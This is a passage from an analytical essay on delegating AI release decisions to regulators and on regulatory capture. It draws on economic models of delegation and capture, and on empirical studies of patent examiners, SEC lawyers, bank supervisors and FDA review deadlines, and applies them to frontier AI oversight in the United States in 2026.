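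Hierarchies also complicate Dessein's result. The expert speaks directly to the decision-maker in *Accept or Reject?*, but *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* puts a senior official between a minister and a junior expert. If the senior official is biased in the opposite direction from the junior, his filtering can make the junior's reports more informative, and for some range of bias the minister should then keep the decision. These comparisons all assume the expert already has his information. If he has to work to acquire it, a principal who keeps the final say may make better use of the information, but the expert may gather less of it.

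### Discretion as payment for expertise

Officials also decide whether to become experts. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, model a legislature and an official over two periods. Some officials, the "zealots", care about policy, and others, the "slackers", care only about pay. Learning the field takes effort, and the government cannot reward it with money. The legislature can only offer experts more discretion. Slackers don't value discretion, so they never learn the field, and they leave after one period because private employers then pay more. Zealots learn the field and stay if the discretion is worth the effort and the lost pay.

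The legislature therefore gets either an agency with no expertise and no discretion, or one whose experts make policy and bend it toward their own views, which Gailmard and Patty call "politicized competence". Neither agency has neutral experts who faithfully carry out the legislature's wishes. This result assumes that the legislature and the zealots disagree to some extent, and that the effort of acquiring expertise is worthwhile over a career but not over a short stay. Secure tenure makes zealots willing to put in more effort, because an official who may lose his job next year can't count on using what he learns. The legislature may prefer the agency without experts if there is little uncertainty or if the zealots' views are too far from its own.

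In Gailmard and Patty's model, the legislature accepts an official's bias in order to get expertise, whereas the basic model treated bias as a defect in whichever official the principal happened to have. People willing to test frontier AI models on a government salary probably have strong views about AI, whether they fear it or want the United States to lead in it, so a legislature that offers discretion to attract them will also have to accept those views.

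### When the applicant produces the evidence

Even a highly motivated official who reviews an application starts from evidence that the applicant produced. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting (2007) model a firm that knows more about its product than the regulator does. The firm can run experiments that everyone can observe before it submits the product for the regulator to approve or veto. The regulator sees only the products that firms choose to submit, and Carpenter and Ting stress that firms choose with the regulator's likely response in mind.

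When experimentation is short, wrongful approvals are more likely for large firms, which can test cheaply, and wrongful refusals are concentrated among small ones. The pattern reverses when experimentation is long. So a regulator can't tell from a developer's size alone which mistake is more likely.

Henry and Ottaviani (2019) also model a firm that pays for research to win approval. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, conclude from both models that a regulator usually has a higher bar for launching a product than the firm does, so the firm tests more than it otherwise would. But the firm also decides when to stop testing, which affects the standard the regulator should set.

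Suppose a developer and an official both initially think a model has a 50% chance of being safe. Test results are public, and each moves the estimate slightly. Releasing a safe model brings 1 unit of benefit and releasing an unsafe one does 4 units of harm, so the expected benefit of approval equals the expected harm at 80%. If the official approves anything at 80% or above, the developer stops testing as soon as the estimate reaches 80%. The average approval is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the public gains no more than if the official had refused every model.

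The official could instead commit to a standard of 95%, which makes the average approval worth 0.75. If testing is so cheap that developers give up only on hopeless cases, about 53% of models will reach the standard, for a gain of 0.39 per model reviewed. But the commitment is hard to keep, because when a developer stops at 92%, approving the model would bring a gain of 0.6 and refusing it looks perverse. An official with full discretion would give in, and developers who expected this would stop at 80%. A fixed standard can therefore help even an unbiased official. The standard shouldn't be too high, because testing costs money and some developers would abandon safe models before reaching it.

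Both published models assume that the regulator can observe every test. A developer that can hide tests can defeat the standard. Suppose a safe model always passes a certain red-team exercise, in which testers try to misuse the model, and an unsafe model passes one time in five. A single pass raises the estimated probability that the model is safe from 50% to 83%, which is enough for approval at the 80% standard. Now suppose the developer privately repeats the exercise with up to five sets of testers and submits only the first pass. An unsafe model will pass at least once 67% of the time, so a pass should raise the estimate only to 60%. An official who doesn't know about the repeats will still calculate 83% and approve the model.

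This is harder to do in the drug industry. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a company must register a drug with the FDA before studying it in people, and that clinics, funders and outside statisticians all know about the trial. An AI developer can run an evaluation overnight on its own computers.

### Signing without deciding

An official who depends on the developer's file has formal authority but may have little real authority. The developer has chosen the tests, the version of the model and when to submit. The official approves because the file meets his standard and he has no evidence of his own to challenge it. Counting his refusals would not show who has real authority. If he never refuses, he may be approving whatever he receives, or his standard may be so strict that developers submit only models that will pass.

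An uninformed official can still use his formal authority to extract information. Aghion and Tirole give an example in which a superior knows that one of the options would harm her, but not which one. If her subordinate can produce verifiable evidence, she can withhold approval until he proves that his proposal isn't the harmful one. An official could likewise refuse a release until the developer rules out a particular danger. This works only for dangers that the official knows to ask about and that a test can rule out.

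The developer may not volunteer the others. In the same model, a subordinate whose aims are far from his superior's withholds information that would help her investigate, because she might overrule him if she knew more. He would share it if she could not overrule him. An official's power to refuse a release may therefore give a developer a reason to tell the official less, unless the law also compels disclosure.

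### The case for supervisors with broad powers

One remedy is to let officials inspect the developer directly. Peter Wills argues for this in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, by analogy with banking. Bank supervisors can demand almost any document, question staff and attend internal meetings, and they have wide discretion over what to investigate and how to respond. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Wills would give the supervisors of AI developers similar access, along with powers to prohibit, delay, modify or undo a deployment.

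He accepts that discretion is risky and would use supervision only where it is necessary. His argument has four premises:

1. Frontier AI could do immense harm and immense good, and regulation should avoid the first without giving up the second.
2. No other form of regulation can achieve this.
3. Supervision could achieve it.
4. The goal is important enough to outweigh the risks of giving public servants so much discretion.

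The first premise requires only that both outcomes be possible, which many participants in the American debate already assume. The second is harder to defend. The best argument for it is that fixed rules and standard reports go out of date quickly and let developers prepare for exactly what the regulator will check. But Carpenter and Ezell note that many industries combine approval, liability and other forms of regulation, and that a good case for one does not rule out another.

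The premise also joins access to information with authority over releases, but a legislature could separate them. It could let inspectors see nearly everything but leave them few decisions about releases. Inspectors would still have some discretion, because they would have to choose what to ask for, but much less than if they decided which models the public gets.

Supervision could work only if supervisors can find what they need. Access to test logs would make it much harder for a developer to hide failed runs. But a team of 20 can't read everything a large company produces, so it will depend partly on summaries the company writes.

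Hiring enough people to do the work would not cost a government much. Placing teams as large as the Federal Reserve's at five AI developers would take 75 to 100 specialists. If we assume each costs $400,000 a year with overheads, which may be low, the total would be $30 million to $40 million a year. That is several times CAISI's budget but about half of what Britain spends on its own institute.

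Keeping experts may be harder than hiring them. Gailmard and Patty's model partly supports Wills, because broad powers would attract experts who care about policy. However, such experts also need secure jobs, and the Commerce Department fired a director of its testing centre within days of hiring him. The model also assumes that acquiring expertise doesn't raise private pay so much that officials who don't care about policy acquire it too, but private employers pay very well for skill at testing frontier models. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) found that the pay and promotion policies an agency needs to keep committed experts differ considerably depending on whether their expertise is valuable elsewhere. A public body could probably hire enough people to check a developer's work on a few dangers, but it is much less likely to match the developer's general knowledge of its own model.

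The fourth premise compares the value of the goal with the danger of discretion, but high stakes increase both. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a larger prize for the principal makes losing control of the decision worse for her. But it also leads her to investigate more herself if she keeps control, which discourages her subordinate from investigating, so the effect on how much she should delegate is ambiguous. Wills thinks supervisors often use their powers effectively, but that claim depends on the record of bank supervision, not on how high the stakes are.

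The power to undo a deployment has some support in theory. Aghion and Tirole consider a case where the subordinate can act without prior approval and the superior can reverse his decision, but loses something by doing so. She therefore reverses him only when the stakes are high, which preserves more of his initiative than prior approval would. This could work for a model that the developer can switch off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. It could not work once the public has been able to download a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and it would not repair harm already done.

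The argument supports giving supervisors wide access more strongly than it supports giving them wide freedom to approve. Seeing the failed tests counters the developer's main advantage, but letting a supervisor approve whatever he likes brings back the problem of the biased official.

### What drug-style approval would require of developers

Under approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, a firm must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a detailed scheme of this kind for frontier AI. It cites the FDA as a precedent but borrows most of its procedure from the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft types.

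The process would cover any model that a developer planned to train with more than a set amount of computing power. The developer would first need permission to train the model. To get permission, the developer would describe the model, give a timetable and an estimate of how its capabilities would progress, and show that the agreed safety and security measures were in place.

The regulator would monitor training and, during it, list the requirements for release. The developer would meanwhile plan experiments to show that the model met each requirement. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would verify them. A model that met the requirements would receive a "deployment card" stating how the developer could legally release it. The developer would then have continuing safety and security duties.

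Fixing the requirements and experiments before the results are known would make it harder for a developer to search for tests that its model happens to pass. But the developer would still design the experiments, so an official who couldn't recognize a weak design would have only formal authority. *Certified Safe* itself says that writing a complete list of requirements and creating reliable experiments for each are major obstacles.

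Carpenter and Ezell note that drug reviewers usually know what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and have established ways to measure it and estimate its probability. For frontier AI, there may be no sound basis for assigning probabilities to the worst harms. It is also unclear what the regulated product is, and several companies may be involved in building and deploying it. As in the drug industry, there are few leading developers, and they earn most from their newest products, so each has reason to keep the good opinion of an official who will review its next one.

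Drug regulators also get help from insurers, who generally won't pay for a product that isn't on an approved list. An AI developer could use an unapproved model internally, to write software or do research, without any customer or insurer finding out. *Certified Safe* lists such use among its main enforcement problems. To address it, the paper proposes starting regulation before training, improving the tracking of large-scale computing and strengthening legal protection for employees who report violations.

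## What regulatory capture is and how to recognise it

The delegation models assume that the official is already biased and don't explain why. Theories of capture try to explain how an industry can bias an official or the rules he applies. They also offer ways to check whether the industry was responsible for the bias.

### From Stigler to Carpenter and Moss

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) gives the classic economic account, which treats regulation as something that industries demand and politicians supply. An industry may want subsidies, fixed prices, limits on substitute products or barriers against new firms, and it can offer votes and money in return. A few large firms will organise because each stands to gain a lot, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not. Capture in this sense often means too much regulation, such as a licence that only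 established AI developers can afford.

Later writers also count rules that are too weak as capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 conference paper by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, includes lax enforcement and the absence of any regulation, if industry influence caused it and the public is worse off.

Stigler thought researchers could infer a regulation's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this has led people to see capture nearly everywhere. One of their examples is the federal standard for workplace cotton dust. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms stopped asking for changes to the standard once they complied with it, and presumed they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss answer that rules also survive because American institutions make any change difficult, or because the public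 supports them.

In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one observer with a stake in the matter expected it to happen.

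The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes the definition that Carpenter and Moss put in place of such inferences. Someone who alleges capture has to show three things:

1. what the public interest required;
2. that regulation, as written or as applied, consistently or repeatedly moved away from it and toward the industry's interest;
3. that the industry intended this shift and acted to cause it.

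People disagree most about how to define the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests deriving it from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. Outsiders can then compare an official's actions with the statute, but this won't show them whether the industry shaped the statute itself.

Carpenter also treats capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would do better if the legislature abolished the regulation or replaced the agency.

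*Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of the book, points out that this test is demanding. Most industry influence happens in private, so some real cases of capture will fail the test for lack of evidence, and a failed test doesn't show that an agency is free of capture.

### Reward, dependence and shared outlook

An industry can reward an official with money, gifts or the prospect of a job. Wei and colleagues report that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer became a policy executive at Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at the senator's first AI forum. That suggests Microsoft had better access, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a decision in return.

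An industry can also control what the official knows. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that debating technical details with AI companies was like debating the military about its own statistics. Even if the official is unbiased, every decision he makes can favor the developer that selected the facts. Test results that the developer did not select would help him more than a limit designed to counter bias, which would not address this problem.

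In a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak described a third route, which he called cultural capture. He argued that financial regulators more readily accepted the views of people they saw as part of their own group, looked up to, or knew socially. An official captured this way sincerely believes the industry is right, so a ban on later employment won't change his mind.

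A shared outlook doesn't fit the definition of capture well, because the industry may have done nothing to create it. An official who used to work at an AI developer may trust its safety team because he knows them. If the developer never cultivates or exploits that trust, the official is biased, but the case doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's third condition.

### Mistakes that resemble capture

Suppose an official approves a model and attackers then use it to shut down a hospital network. Capture by the developer is one of several possible explanations for the approval, though it is the one critics will probably give.

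| Explanation | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | The developer acted to tilt decisions its way | Offers, pressure or hidden results, followed by repeated leniency |
| Honest disagreement | The official gave benefits more weight than his critics do | Equal leniency toward developers who have no access to him |
| Incompetence | He missed or misread the evidence | Mistakes in both directions, including some that hurt developers |
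| Ordinary lobbying | The developer argued its case and convinced him on the merits | Arguments that opponents could answer, and a decision within the statute's aims |
| Political control | An elected superior told him to approve | Instructions from above, with no industry request behind them |

Officials need information that developers have about their models, so contact between them is weak evidence of capture. Wei and colleagues stress that capture requires both influence and a harmful result.

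Political control is harder to separate from capture. A president may want a model released to compete with China or to promote economic growth, and an official who obeys is doing what his principal wants. The public may suffer as much as it would under capture, but the remedies conflict. Closer supervision by elected superiors can restrain an official who favors the industry, but it also strengthens political control. The two can also occur together. If the industry has won over the superior, a loyal official will carry out a captured policy, so an investigator also has to examine the superiors of whoever signed the approval.

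### How a firm buys silence

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built a formal model of capture by reward in 1991. In their version, Congress relies on an agency to learn about a regulated firm's costs. The same reasoning works for a developer with a flawed AI model:

1. The official investigates and sometimes finds proof of the flaw. He can show it or hide it, but he can't forge it.
2. The developer gains if he hides it, because the release goes ahead.
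3. The developer can therefore offer him part of the gain for his silence. It has to disguise the favor, so some of the value is lost on the way.
4. The principal, who foresees this, can promise him at least as much for showing the proof as the developer could give him for hiding it.
5. She can also reduce what the developer gains from silence, which makes honesty cheaper to buy.

Suppose 20% of models have a serious flaw and the official finds proof in half of those cases, so he has proof in 10% of reviews. Showing the proof blocks the release and costs the developer 100. The developer would therefore pay up to 100 to keep it hidden, but a disguised favor, such as a well-paid job two years later, is worth only 40% of its cost to the official. A reward of 40 for each proven flaw is then just enough to keep him honest, and it costs an average of 4 per review. If the principal offers no reward,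 the official hides his proof and the flawed model is released. If each such release does 300 of harm, the average loss is 30 per review, so the principal is better off paying the reward.

If she permits only a narrow release when the official reports no flaw, the developer gains just 25 from the official's silence, so the reward falls to 10 and costs an average of 1 per review. But if the narrower release also deprives the public of benefits worth 5 per review, the total loss is 6. That is more than the 4 she pays under the wide release, so she should keep the wide release.

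That changes if favors are easy to arrange. If they keep 80% of their value, honesty costs an average of 8 with the wide release, while the narrow release costs 5 + 2 = 7, so she should let less depend on what the official reports. Laffont and Tirole found more generally that a principal who fears capture should reduce what interest groups have at stake in the agency's decisions.

Unlike a bonus for correct approvals, this reward is for proof, which the principal can check when she sees it. She still can't reward an official for a flaw he never looked for, and if the proof is ambiguous, the reward gives him a reason to exaggerate. Publishing every test result automatically might be simpler, because nobody could then pay him to withhold results.

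In the basic model, the official's bias *b* stays the same whatever rules the principal writes. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the official starts with no sympathy for the firm. He becomes biased when his silence becomes valuable to the firm, and his bias depends on the principal's rules. An official who was scrupulous about minor updates may not be when a release is worth billions. Replacing him won't help, because the developer can make his successor the same offer.

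The model also complicates the earlier result that uncertainty favors discretion, because the principal's ignorance gives the developer a reason to reward the official for staying silent. The model covers only rewards, so it explains little about an official who relies on the developer's file or shares the developer's outlook.

### What AI policy experts reported in 2024

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, one of them with a group. They spoke to current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, mostly in the United States. They did not contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

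| Channel | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by presenting regulation as a gift to China | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding and computing power for academics | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and company executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The majority worried about weak rules or none at all, the reverse of Stigler's classic case. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. Nobody said regulators identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak thought financial regulators had identified with banks.

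The interviewees also named 14 goals that AI regulation should serve. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, but innovation, fairness and competitiveness each came up in only a few. Anyone applying Carpenter and Moss's first condition to AI will have to choose among such goals or find a statute that already specifies which to pursue.

These counts measure how often experts mentioned a channel, and a frequently mentioned channel may still change few decisions. The sample was small and not random, and the table of channels may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues looked for harmful influence and excluded cases where industry involvement helped the public. The interviews also took place before any of the governments concerned was enforcing rules on general-purpose models, so they are better evidence of how companies tried to shape laws than of how officials behave when reviewing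 releases.

### Whether capture is a reason not to have a regulator

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues against a central government regulator, partly because it could be captured. He thinks capture often happens without corruption, because officials are in regular contact with companies and find it hard not to defer to those that understand the technology better than they do. But he notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out, and he worries at least as much about lobbying by lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who all have something to lose from AI. A single regulator would give them one place to press for restrictions, such as a rule that a licensed professional must check an AI system's work.

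Carpenter and Moss's definition limits capture to influence by the regulated industry, so a lawyers' lobby that slowed down AI would be exercising ordinary interest-group influence. The public could still be worse off, but this part of Ball's argument is really about concentrating power over a technology that threatens many professions.

Ball proposes that a government commission license several private regulators. A developer certified by the regulator of its choice would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by users who misuse its models. To discourage lax regulation, the commission could revoke a regulator's licence, which would end the protection for all of its clients. Ball also suggests that the regulators' staff might have to sell their shares in AI companies, and that people who recently worked in the industry might be barred from the regulators' boards.

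Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether approval carries a real risk of capture but doesn't settle the question. He concentrates on whether a regulator could define the product, measure the harm and enforce the tests. He cites a study of new drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to conduct further studies. Capture could explain this, but so could weak enforcement powers.

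Carpenter's 2004 article "Protection without capture" models a regulator that learns about products over time and responds to political pressure. Such a regulator can favor some firms over others even if no firm has influenced it. For example, patients may press hard for the first drug for their disease and less hard for the fifth. An approval process that favors established AI developers would therefore not prove that they had captured the regulator.

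Ball could reply that this explains how favoritism might be innocent but doesn't show that it usually is. He could also use Carpenter's analysis against him. Carpenter thinks approval works better in an industry with few producers, because officials can keep track of them. But *Regulatory Capture Recaptured* notes that, in the theory that developed from Stigler's work, concentrated industries are also best placed to capture their regulators. Carpenter also accepts that AI lacks the outside institutions that support drug approval.

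Carpenter could answer that Ball's alternative doesn't avoid capture. Developers would choose their own regulators, and politicians, whom companies can lobby, would appoint members of the commission overseeing the regulators. If most leading developers used the same regulator, the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence because that would strip all of those developers of protection. Moss and Carpenter's conclusion to their book describes capture as neither absolute nor one-dimensional. If capture is usually weak, repairing a regulator may serve the public better than not having one. Carpenter also expects AI rules to be easier to reverse than drug rules, since fewer institutions have grown up around them.

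Ball has the stronger case against giving one office broad, unreviewable power over releases. His argument is weaker against a central regulator with narrow powers and published results, because he concedes that lobbying threatens almost any regulation and his private regulators would face it too. The disagreement depends largely on how strong capture would be, which nobody has measured for AI.

### Applying the test to the United States in 2026

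Carpenter and Moss's first condition is hard to apply to the American episodes of 2026. No federal statute covers releases, so there is no statutory aim against which to judge officials' decisions. The decision to restrict Claude Fable 5 could be judged against its stated ground, national security, but an outsider would still need the technical finding that the government acted on.

The restriction does not look like capture by Anthropic, because it hurt the company. A restriction on one company may benefit its rivals, and Stigler would have expected rivals to seek one, but the accounts from Anthropic and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick contain no sign that any did. The government's decision to lift the controls after eighteen days is more ambiguous, because Anthropic may have fixed the problem or merely negotiated their removal. The Commerce Department's risk evaluation and the full list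 of Anthropic's commitments would help show which.

A better candidate is Executive Order 14409, whose final text cut the government's early access to models from the draft's 90 days to at most 30. The change favors developers. The White House was worried about competitiveness, and Wei and colleagues' interviewees said companies were already pressing that concern on policymakers in 2024. But a president could worry about China without being influenced by companies, and a shorter review might serve the public if 30 days is enough. To show that the third condition is met, an investigator would need the successive drafts and whatever the companies sent to the White House about them.

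The halt to the testing centre's published evaluations is harder to classify. If developers asked for it to keep bad results from the public, it would fit the definition of capture, especially if they did so repeatedly. If the White House acted for its own reasons, it is political control. Correspondence between the developers and the Office of the National Cyber Director would help to settle the question, as would the unpublished evaluations. If most of the evaluations are unfavourable, the developers had a motive to ask for the halt, though this would not prove that they did. Capture is much less likely if most are favourable, because the halt would then have deprived the companies of good publicity.

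## Evidence on officials: careers, fees, deadlines and discretion

Nobody can yet measure capture in American reviews of frontier AI models, because officials have made few decisions and published little about them. Older agencies have better records. Patent examiners have ruled on millions of applications under their own names, and bank supervisors grade the same banks year after year. Researchers have used these records to estimate how much officials' decisions vary with their career plans, their agency's income and the time they have left to decide.

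It is usually hard to tell whether an official who joins a company after approving its products favored the company. He may have approved the products because they were good, and then wanted to work there for the same reason. A study is convincing only to the extent that it can distinguish these two explanations.

### Patent examiners who join the firms they judged

At the US Patent and Trademark Office, an examiner either grants a patent or insists on such narrow claims that the applicant gives up. A supervisor must sign off on each decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) describe this as mostly a "rubber stamp" in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*. Many examiners leave within a few years for the law firms that file applications for inventors. An examiner with two years' experience earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 in 2024, while a patent attorney could start at $160,000.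 Every letter about an application names both the examiner and the law firm.

Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about a million patent applications, from late 2001 to 2015, to the jobs their examiners later took. Examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that went on to hire them. That is about 8 to 12 extra patents per 100 applications, while the office granted 63 of every 100 overall.

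Within each technical unit, the office assigns applications almost at random, so examiners could not choose easy cases from firms they liked. The lower estimate also adjusts for the possibility that some examiners are generous to everyone and that some firms file better applications, so it reflects how a particular examiner treated a particular firm.

That could still reflect an honest liking for the firm's work, so Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for signs of job-hunting:

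- Examiners were also lenient toward firms near the one that hired them, where they might have hoped to work. The extra grants were 5 per 100 applications for firms in the same postal district and 2.3 for firms elsewhere in the same city.
- In years of weak private hiring, the effect for future employers averaged 7.4 per 100 applications. In years of strong hiring it was 16.
- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old colleges, and people often take jobs near where they studied. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.

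Patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents. This is further evidence against the innocent explanation that examiners simply recognized good applications, since one would then expect more citations.

Tabakovic and Wollmann's working paper has not been peer reviewed, and an examiner may still have had a private reason to prefer one firm. They do not claim that anyone struck a deal, and none would be needed, since an examiner who is about to ask a firm for a job could favor it just to avoid annoying it.

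They also warn against concluding that the government should restrict later employment. Excluding patents granted to future or prospective employers, patents granted by examiners who left received 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents. These examiners may be good at their jobs but biased toward a few firms, and a ban might keep them from joining the patent office. In the basic delegation model, the official has the same bias, *b*, toward every applicant. Here the bias depends on who is applying, so a limit on discretion tight enough for the favored firms would be too tight for the rest.

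### SEC lawyers who gain from being tough

The prospect of a private job can also make an official tougher. Trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sues companies that misstate their accounts, often leave for law firms that defend such companies. A lawyer might go easy on defendants to please a future employer, or win heavy penalties to show his skill.

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. In cases with monetary damages, these lawyers won more than their colleagues did. They were no more likely to refer a case for criminal prosecution or to charge the chief executive personally.

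The pattern was stronger among lawyers who joined firms that specialized in defending clients against the SEC. Lawyers who joined a firm at the 75th percentile of specialization won 28% more in damages than those who joined a firm at the median. Their cases were also 6.8% more likely to lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive.

The study had no random assignment, so ability could explain the result, since able lawyers may win bigger cases and also get better job offers. deHaan and colleagues adjusted for law school, experience and the likelihood of leaving, and the result held. They also note that if ability were the explanation, the best lawyers who left should have been tougher wherever they went next, but only those who left for specialist firms were. This is reasonable evidence, though weaker than the patent study's comparison of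 the same examiner's decisions across firms.

Some outcomes also suggested leniency. They were weaker when lawyers who later joined specialist firms had worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when the firm they joined employed many former SEC staff. In these cases, the firm might be paying for contacts.

The study's main gap is that it covers only cases the SEC filed, so it would miss a lawyer who dropped an investigation as a favor to a future employer. To address this, deHaan and colleagues looked at cases with heavy press coverage, which would be hard to drop, and found no difference, but the test is indirect. In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) write that the research is inconclusive on whether departing staff have weakened SEC enforcement.

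The two studies can both be right, because it matters what the employer is paying for. A patent examiner judges applications from a firm he may later join, and that firm benefits immediately if he is generous. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC sells skill in fighting prosecutors, so it has reason to hire a formidable one. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) likewise reports that the literature's conclusions vary by agency.

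Officials may also come from industry. In a smaller set of 195 pairings of lawyers with cases, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. This is modest evidence against assuming that former industry employees will be lenient with their old colleagues.

Former officials can influence those who remain. *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies* (Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, 2023) finds that nearly one in three US banks has a director who used to regulate banks or advise a bank regulator. Regulators disciplined these banks less, and the banks shifted more risk onto taxpayers. The paper attributes this to bias among the regulators, not to bargains or to inside knowledge of how to evade the rules. If so, the leniency comes from something closer to a shared outlook than to bought silence. But the connections may not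 cause the extra risk-taking, because banks choose their own directors, and a bank that plans to take risks has more reason to want a well-connected one.

### Two supervisors for the same bank

Officials can also differ because they work for different governments. American banks with state charters have both a state and a federal supervisor. Since the mid-1990s the two have taken turns examining many of these banks, every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends with a rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).

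*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this rotation to compare federal and state supervisors from 1996 to 2010. The supervisors take turns on a fixed schedule regardless of a bank's condition, so the same bank can be compared under each. If both applied the same rules in the same way, each should have made about half the downgrades. Federal supervisors made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of the serious ones, to a rating of 3 or worse. State supervisors made 55% of the upgrades, partly reversing the federal downgrades.

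The average gap between the two was about a third of the usual variation in a bank's rating over time. It was largest for the quality of the bank's management, the part of the rating that depends most on the examiner's judgment. Under federal supervision, banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans and lower profits.

In an earlier version of the study, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) partly attributed some states' greater leniency to capture by the industry. By 2013 they found no support for corruption, which they defined to include the hope of a job at a bank. State supervisors were more lenient where local unemployment was high, and where they lacked money and skilled staff.

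A state supervisor who hesitates to crack down on a bank in a struggling town may be doing what his legislature wants. That is political control or an honest difference over priorities, and banning supervisors from working for banks would not affect it. If the cause is instead a lack of resources, more money for examiners might help.

The study's weak point is that stricter ratings are not necessarily more accurate. Bank failures were more common in states with lenient supervisors, which suggests that the federal examiners were often right. But that comparison is between states and doesn't rely on the rotation, so other differences between the states could explain it. The rotation covered only banks rated 1 or 2, most of them small. State regulators also objected that two of the four researchers worked in the Federal Reserve System, which employs some of the federal supervisors. The state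 regulators' professional association, CSBS (2012), sent the researchers comments on the first version.

### When a fee buys influence

Industries often pay for their own regulation. A fee gives the payer influence over a decision mainly if the payer can withhold the money or take it elsewhere. An evaluator chosen by a developer may lose next year's contract over an unwelcome report, but an agency that by law collects a fee from every applicant keeps its income whether it approves or refuses.

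American drug companies have paid the FDA under the second arrangement since 1992. A company now owes more than $4 million when it submits a full new-drug application with clinical data. It cannot apply to another American agency instead, and the FDA does not refund the fee if it refuses the application after review. In fiscal year 2024, industry fees supplied about 46% of the FDA's total budget of roughly $7 billion, and well over half of its spending on human drugs.

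An individual reviewer therefore has no financial reason to approve a particular drug. But the agency needs the money, and the law authorizing the fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates with the industry over what the fees will pay for, including how fast reviews should be. The industry has more influence over these terms than over any one decision. Congress could reduce that influence by funding the reviewers itself, but the agency would then depend on yearly appropriations. It originally accepted fees because it could not hire enough reviewers without them.

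Bank supervision is somewhere between the two. Kisin and Manela (2014), in *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, examine the link between bank regulators' funding and their incentives. A bank chooses its supervisor by choosing a state or national charter. Agarwal and colleagues note that small banks tend to prefer state charters, partly because the supervisory fees are lower. They also describe how the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 by changing its legal form, after its previous federal supervisors had begun to scrutinize its property appraisals and some of its riskier loans. A fee set by law can work much like a fee paid to a chosen evaluator if the firm can choose which law applies.

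### Approvals just before the deadline

In 1992, the FDA agreed to target dates for finishing its reviews in return for fees from drug companies. Either an approval or a refusal meets the target, but a reviewer who still has doubts a week before the deadline may find it easier to approve than to write a defensible refusal, especially when patients are waiting.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested this in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2008. They found that after the law took effect, approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadlines. They also compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. The drugs approved in those two months had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving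 a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind.

Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so these estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the withdrawal odds ratio ran from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2 of every 100 drugs approved at other times are eventually withdrawn, the central estimate implies about 10 of every 100 for drugs approved near the deadline, but the interval allows anything from under 3 to 36.

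FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data gave wrong approval dates for some of the drugs, and that their own analysis did not support the finding. Carpenter and his colleagues corrected the data and maintained their conclusion. A 2012 study by Carpenter and a different group, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, again found more safety problems among drugs approved shortly before a deadline.

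Timing also depends on the application, because difficult ones take longer and are more likely to reach the deadline whatever the reviewers do. The bunching of decisions around deadlines is good evidence that deadlines change when officials decide. It is plausible that deadlines also make the decisions worse, but the evidence for that is weaker.

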